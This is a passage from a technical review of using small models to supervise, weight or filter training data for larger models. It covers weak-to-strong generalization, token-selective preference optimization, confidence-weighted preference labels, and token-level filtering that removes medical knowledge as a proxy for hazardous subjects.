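Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model often has the ability to do the task already, so the weak labels only have to bring it out. In line with this, larger models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. An extra loss term that rewarded the strong model for confidence in its own predictions raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent for the widest gap between the two models. But with a large gap, accuracy often began to fall before the model had finished one pass through the data, because it was learning the supervisor's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, that the weak model has to be accurate and well calibrated (its confidence has to match how often it is right) and that the strong model shouldn't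 train on its labels for too long.

Token weighting is a much easier problem because its targets come from the text. In these experiments, the ceiling is a strong model trained on correct targets, which token weighting has from the start. A model would still learn from real text if its token weights were random, but it would learn nothing useful about the task from random labels. The success of a 1-billion-parameter scorer with an 8-billion-parameter model is therefore little evidence about whether a weak supervisor could correct a strong model when nobody has the right answers.

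Even the label experiments may be too easy. Burns and colleagues point out that their strong models were pretrained on plenty of human-level work, and that future models may imitate human errors more easily than these models imitated the errors of small models.

### Choosing tokens in preference training

Preference training falls between these two cases. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. The standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, with a frozen reference model as the baseline. Each label covers a whole response, even though much of a rejected response may be good.

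Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, use a small model to find the tokens that account for the preference:

1. Fine-tune a small model on ordinary chat data and keep a frozen copy as the starting point.
2. Train the small model further with DPO on the preference pairs, then freeze it too.
3. Score every token as log(probability after preference training / probability at the starting point).
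4. Keep the 30 percent of tokens with the highest scores in each chosen response and the 30 percent with the lowest scores in each rejected one.
5. Train the larger model to raise the average log probability of the kept tokens in the chosen response relative to those in the rejected one.

The score has the same form as excess loss, but both models are small and frozen, so the larger model's progress can't distort the score. The small models' general weaknesses also mostly cancel out, which may not have happened when TinyLlama scored tokens for Llama-2.

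Yang and colleagues prove that this ratio acts as a reward for each token, assuming that the reward for a response is the sum of its tokens' rewards. But preferences between whole responses determine only the totals, and other ways of dividing a total among the tokens would fit the same preferences. In the derivation, a token's reward equals the scaled log ratio plus a difference between two other terms, which cancel when one compares whole responses but not at a single token. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring tokens matter most.

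In the main experiments, scorers with about 1 billion parameters chose the training tokens for five models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. All five models scored higher on Arena-Hard and length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 than when trained with any of four competing methods that use every token. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult queries, the lead over the next best method was 0.6 to 1.0 points, or three to five queries. Any one of these leads could easily be due to chance, but their consistency is fairly good evidence for the method as a whole.

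It is less clear that token selection produced the gains. When Yang and colleagues varied the share of tokens kept, the AlpacaEval win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model rose from 8.4 percent with one tenth of the tokens to 14.8 percent with half, then stayed around 14.7 percent up to nine tenths. Keeping more than half apparently neither helped nor hurt, so the lead over other methods may come from another part of the loss.

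Selection looked more useful with poor data. On an older, lower-quality preference dataset, the four competing methods lowered the Arena-Hard score of a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model from 12.0 to between 9.5 and 11.7, while training on selected tokens raised it to 13.6. The method was weakest on mathematics and coding, where it won 40 percent of its comparisons. Yang and colleagues suspect that learning from scattered tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning.

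### When the scorer is too weak

Scorer size had a large effect here, though it had little effect in the Llama-3 context extension. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates for a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The figures for the smallest and largest scorers are calculated from the differences Yang and colleagues report.

| Training | Scorer's size relative to the trained model | Win rate (%) |
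|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 5.0 |
| DPO on every token | – | 12.8 |
| Selection, 70M scorer | 1/99 | 5.7 |
| Selection, 410M scorer | 1/17 | 13.0 |
| Selection, 1B scorer | 1/7 | 14.3 |
| Selection, 1.4B scorer | 1/5 | 14.8 |

Preference training with the 70-million-parameter scorer had almost no benefit. The smaller scorers gave most tokens similar scores. Yet training with a scorer that had one-seventeenth as many parameters as the trained model matched DPO.

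Too little training also made a scorer harmful. Yang and colleagues trained TinyLlama scorers on different shares of about 61,000 preference pairs. When the scorer was trained on less than 40 percent of the pairs, the 1.1-billion-parameter model ended up worse than before preference training. The threshold rose to 50 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and 70 percent for the 13-billion-parameter one. The larger Llama-2 model seems to have needed a better scorer. Its threshold wasn't higher just because it had less to gain, since both Llama-2 models gained about nine points from a fully trained scorer.

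Bad token selection can probably do this much damage because preference training also lowers the probabilities of tokens selected from rejected responses. In ordinary pretraining, every token that a scorer keeps is an actual continuation of the text. In a rejected response, a poor scorer may select harmless words, which the larger model then learns to avoid. The TinyLlama results fit this explanation. Keeping 90 percent of the tokens in rejected responses instead of 10 percent lowered the win rate at four of the five settings for chosen responses.

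### Stronger reference models

*Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (Dong, 2025) tests scorers as large as the trained model or much larger. The score is the usual excess loss for chosen responses and its negative for rejected ones, and the loss includes the top 40 percent of tokens. The table gives Arena-Hard win rates for two unnamed models. The large reference model had 10 billion parameters for training the smaller model and 33 billion for training the larger one.

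| Method | 0.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on every token | 13.4 | 16.6 |
| Selection, reference of equal size | 14.5 | 17.9 |
| Distillation from the large reference | 20.3 | 24.7 |
| Selection, large reference | 22.5 | 26.9 |

Selection with a reference of equal size gained 1.1 and 1.3 points over DPO, or about six queries out of 500. The large references gained 9 to 10 points, which Dong attributes to more accurate token selection. But the reference model is also part of the loss, so it affects how strongly each pair changes the trained model. With the 10-billion-parameter reference, keeping 80 percent of the tokens still scored 19.3, so about 6 of the 9 points came with very little selection. The experiments include no reference smaller than the trained model, so they can't show how a weak one would do.

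Some of the benefit may be available without a separate scorer. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains only on tokens whose probability under the model being trained is below the average for that response. These tokens tend to have the largest gradients. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, this rule did better than training on every token, and it added no computation.

### Weighting whole pairs by a weak model's confidence

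Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, combine weak labels with loss weights in a method called confidence-weighted preference optimization, or CW-PO. They train a small model on human preferences, usually for 30 percent of the pairs, to give each response a numerical score. The small model then labels the remaining pairs by marking the response with the higher score as the better one. Each pair's loss gets the weight

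w = 2 · (σ(score of better response − score of worse response) − 0.5)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Two equal scores give a weight of 0, a difference of 1 gives about 0.46, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.91. The larger model therefore learns mostly from pairs about which the small one is confident.

The small models were OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and they agreed with human labels on only 63 to 69 percent of pairs. Afzali and colleagues measure success by how often a separate reward model scores the larger model's answer higher after preference training than before. The table shows how many points CW-PO gained over an earlier method that uses a weak model's labels without weighting them.

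| Trained model | Gain on chat data (HH-RLHF) | Gain on summaries (TL;DR) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 3.2 | 14.8 |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| OPT 6.7B | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| OPT 13B | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.8 | 1.2 |

Afzali and colleagues conclude that the gains shrink as the trained model grows. This holds for three of the four series, but not for OPT on chat data. A widening gap in ability between the scorer and the trained model could be the cause, but they also note that a stronger model has less room to improve on its earlier answers. The drop in score for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model may be chance, since each figure comes from one run. With two other preference losses, weighting gained 5.8 and 4.0 points for the same model on the same data.

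Weighting may not explain all of CW-PO's improvement over the earlier method. The earlier method also trains its weak model differently, and that training produced less accurate labels. For OPT-125M on the chat data, its labels matched human labels 52 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for CW-PO's. Afzali and colleagues also tested changing only the formula for the weights. When they used σ of the score difference, which keeps every weight between 0.5 and 1, the average for Qwen fell from 72.7 to 69.4, so giving uncertain pairs very little weight does seem to help.

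CW-PO also beat training on human labels in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Human labels evidently didn't set an upper limit on performance here, as correct labels did in the work of Burns and colleagues. People disagree about preferences, and CW-PO's weights favor clear-cut pairs. The comparison isn't quite even, because each model's starting version had already learned from the responses that its own set of labels preferred, so the models had to beat different earlier answers.

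### Marking tokens that a model should not learn

A small model can also mark text for removal. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of a language model while preserving its knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a proxy for dangerous subjects because they couldn't train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

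They labelled single tokens using a sparse autoencoder built for Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down another model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. Claude models described the features and picked out the medical ones, about 600 of which passed a quality check. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above the mean). It also counted if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one of the features. The second rule lets the procedure mark the whole of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

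Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labeled tokens. The classifier uses a 224-million-parameter language model that reads text in both directions, since the words after "virus" may show whether the word refers to a disease or a computer program. The classifier agreed with the original labels on about 89 percent of tokens.

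The judgments came from models much more capable than the ones being trained. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can apply supervision with little compute, but not that weak supervision is enough. Rathi and Radford note that such labelers will be harder to find as the trained models grow.

Two ways of using the marks were tested. Loss masking gives the marked tokens zero weight in the loss but leaves them in the text. Removal also gives them zero weight, and it replaces each one with a placeholder so the model can't use it as context.

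Both methods were tested on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and had more effect on the larger ones. With removal, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For a model trained without the documents that a classifier marked as medical, the fraction was about 1/30. The 1/7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation, because the largest run used only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest, if computation grows with the square of model size. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, while their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine barely changed.

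Giving unwanted tokens zero weight in the loss (loss masking) was much less effective than removing them. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss matched that of the unfiltered model. Loss masking required three times as much fine-tuning text as a method that suppresses knowledge after training, and removal required thirteen times as much. A model can apparently learn a fair amount about a subject just by using its words as context for predicting others.

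In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested the removal version separately and found a smaller advantage. The table compares this version with dropping whole documents, which always removed 20 percent of the corpus. The last two columns show how much each method raised the loss on correct answers to biology questions, compared with no filtering.

| Model | Tokens removed | Fine-tuning needed, relative to document filtering | Biology loss, token removal | Biology loss, document filtering |
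|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 15% | 1.26× | +0.80 | +0.49 |
| 224M | 15% | 1.51× | +0.61 | +0.30 |
| 521M | 15% | 1.50× | +0.72 | +0.40 |
| 1,030M | 20% | 2.16× | +1.01 | +0.44 |

The advantage rises most in the last row, where the share of removed tokens also rises, so these runs only weakly support the claim that token filtering improves with scale. Token removal also did more damage to biology, which shows that stronger removal harms knowledge outside the target. This result is consistent with Rathi and Radford, who found that token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering did when both methods weakened medicine equally.

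Fine-tuning on only about 230,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of two novels, was enough for even the largest model to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. Some of this fine-tuning may have taught the model the style of medical papers and not much medicine. When it ended, the token-filtered model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered one. Glarou and Jaggi got a much larger effect by regularly training the model to predict medical documents badly, which amounts to giving them a negative weight. Their largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as after document filtering alone.

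### How errors in the classifier carry over

Rathi and Radford tested how much labeling errors matter by flipping some of the classifier's decisions at random. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and each further increase did less additional harm. They also compared several real classifiers, each set to mark 20 percent of the tokens, and the more accurate ones filtered better. A real classifier's mistakes could be worse than random ones if it consistently missed one topic within the subject.

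Lowering the threshold for marking a token can make up for a poor classifier. This removes more of the unwanted subject along with more harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the harmless material from what remains. However, stricter filtering made the models worse on everything. A larger model could also learn more from the few unwanted passages that get through.

Weak labels were less of a problem for tokens than for documents. When a 13-million-parameter classifier labeled the training data for the 224-million-parameter one, the larger classifier became more accurate than its teacher at marking tokens but was consistently worse at marking documents.

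### What a mistake costs

The same error rates can be harmless in one use and serious in another. Suppose a corpus has a million documents, and a classifier is looking for 1,000 of them. It finds 95 percent of those and wrongly marks 1 percent of the rest. It then misses 50 documents and removes 9,990 that it should have kept, so 91 percent of what it removes is a mistake. (These figures are invented.)

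If the 1,000 documents are gibberish that no model can learn from, neither error matters much, because the run only loses 1 percent of its useful text and wastes some updates on 50 bad documents. But if they explain how to make a weapon, the 50 left in may be enough to teach a capable model. The 9,990 useful documents removed by mistake also matter more, because they probably come from neighbouring subjects, such as vaccine research, and the model could lose a useful ability there.

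Audits of real filters have found many wrongly flagged texts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) rechecked 975 documents that a safety classifier had put in its most severe category. Only 2.7 percent belonged there, and 61 percent were benign, including source code and safety data sheets. An audit of flagged documents can't measure how many harmful ones the classifier passed as safe.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined four filters that developers use on pretraining text. Their human annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that the filters marked. That figure comes from two annotators and a sample of 500 sentences chosen to include many disagreements, so it isn't an error rate for the whole web. The mistakes were spread unevenly across groups. Among sentences that at least one filter had marked, a list of sexual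 terms accounted for 77 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 49 percent of those mentioning cisgender people.

They also found 2,948 sentences that all four filters passed but a separate safety model marked as toxic or as representing people in harmful ways. Some of these may be real misses, but the annotators would have kept 91 percent of what such safety models marked, so the number of harmful sentences could be much smaller than 2,948.

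Developers can detect a bad learnability score by comparing the finished model with a uniform baseline. A missed hazard is harder to detect, because a model that scores near chance on a test may still recover the ability after a little fine-tuning. Users can also put the missing information in a prompt, which no change to the training data can prevent. Rathi and Radford therefore recommend combining filtering with safeguards applied after pretraining.
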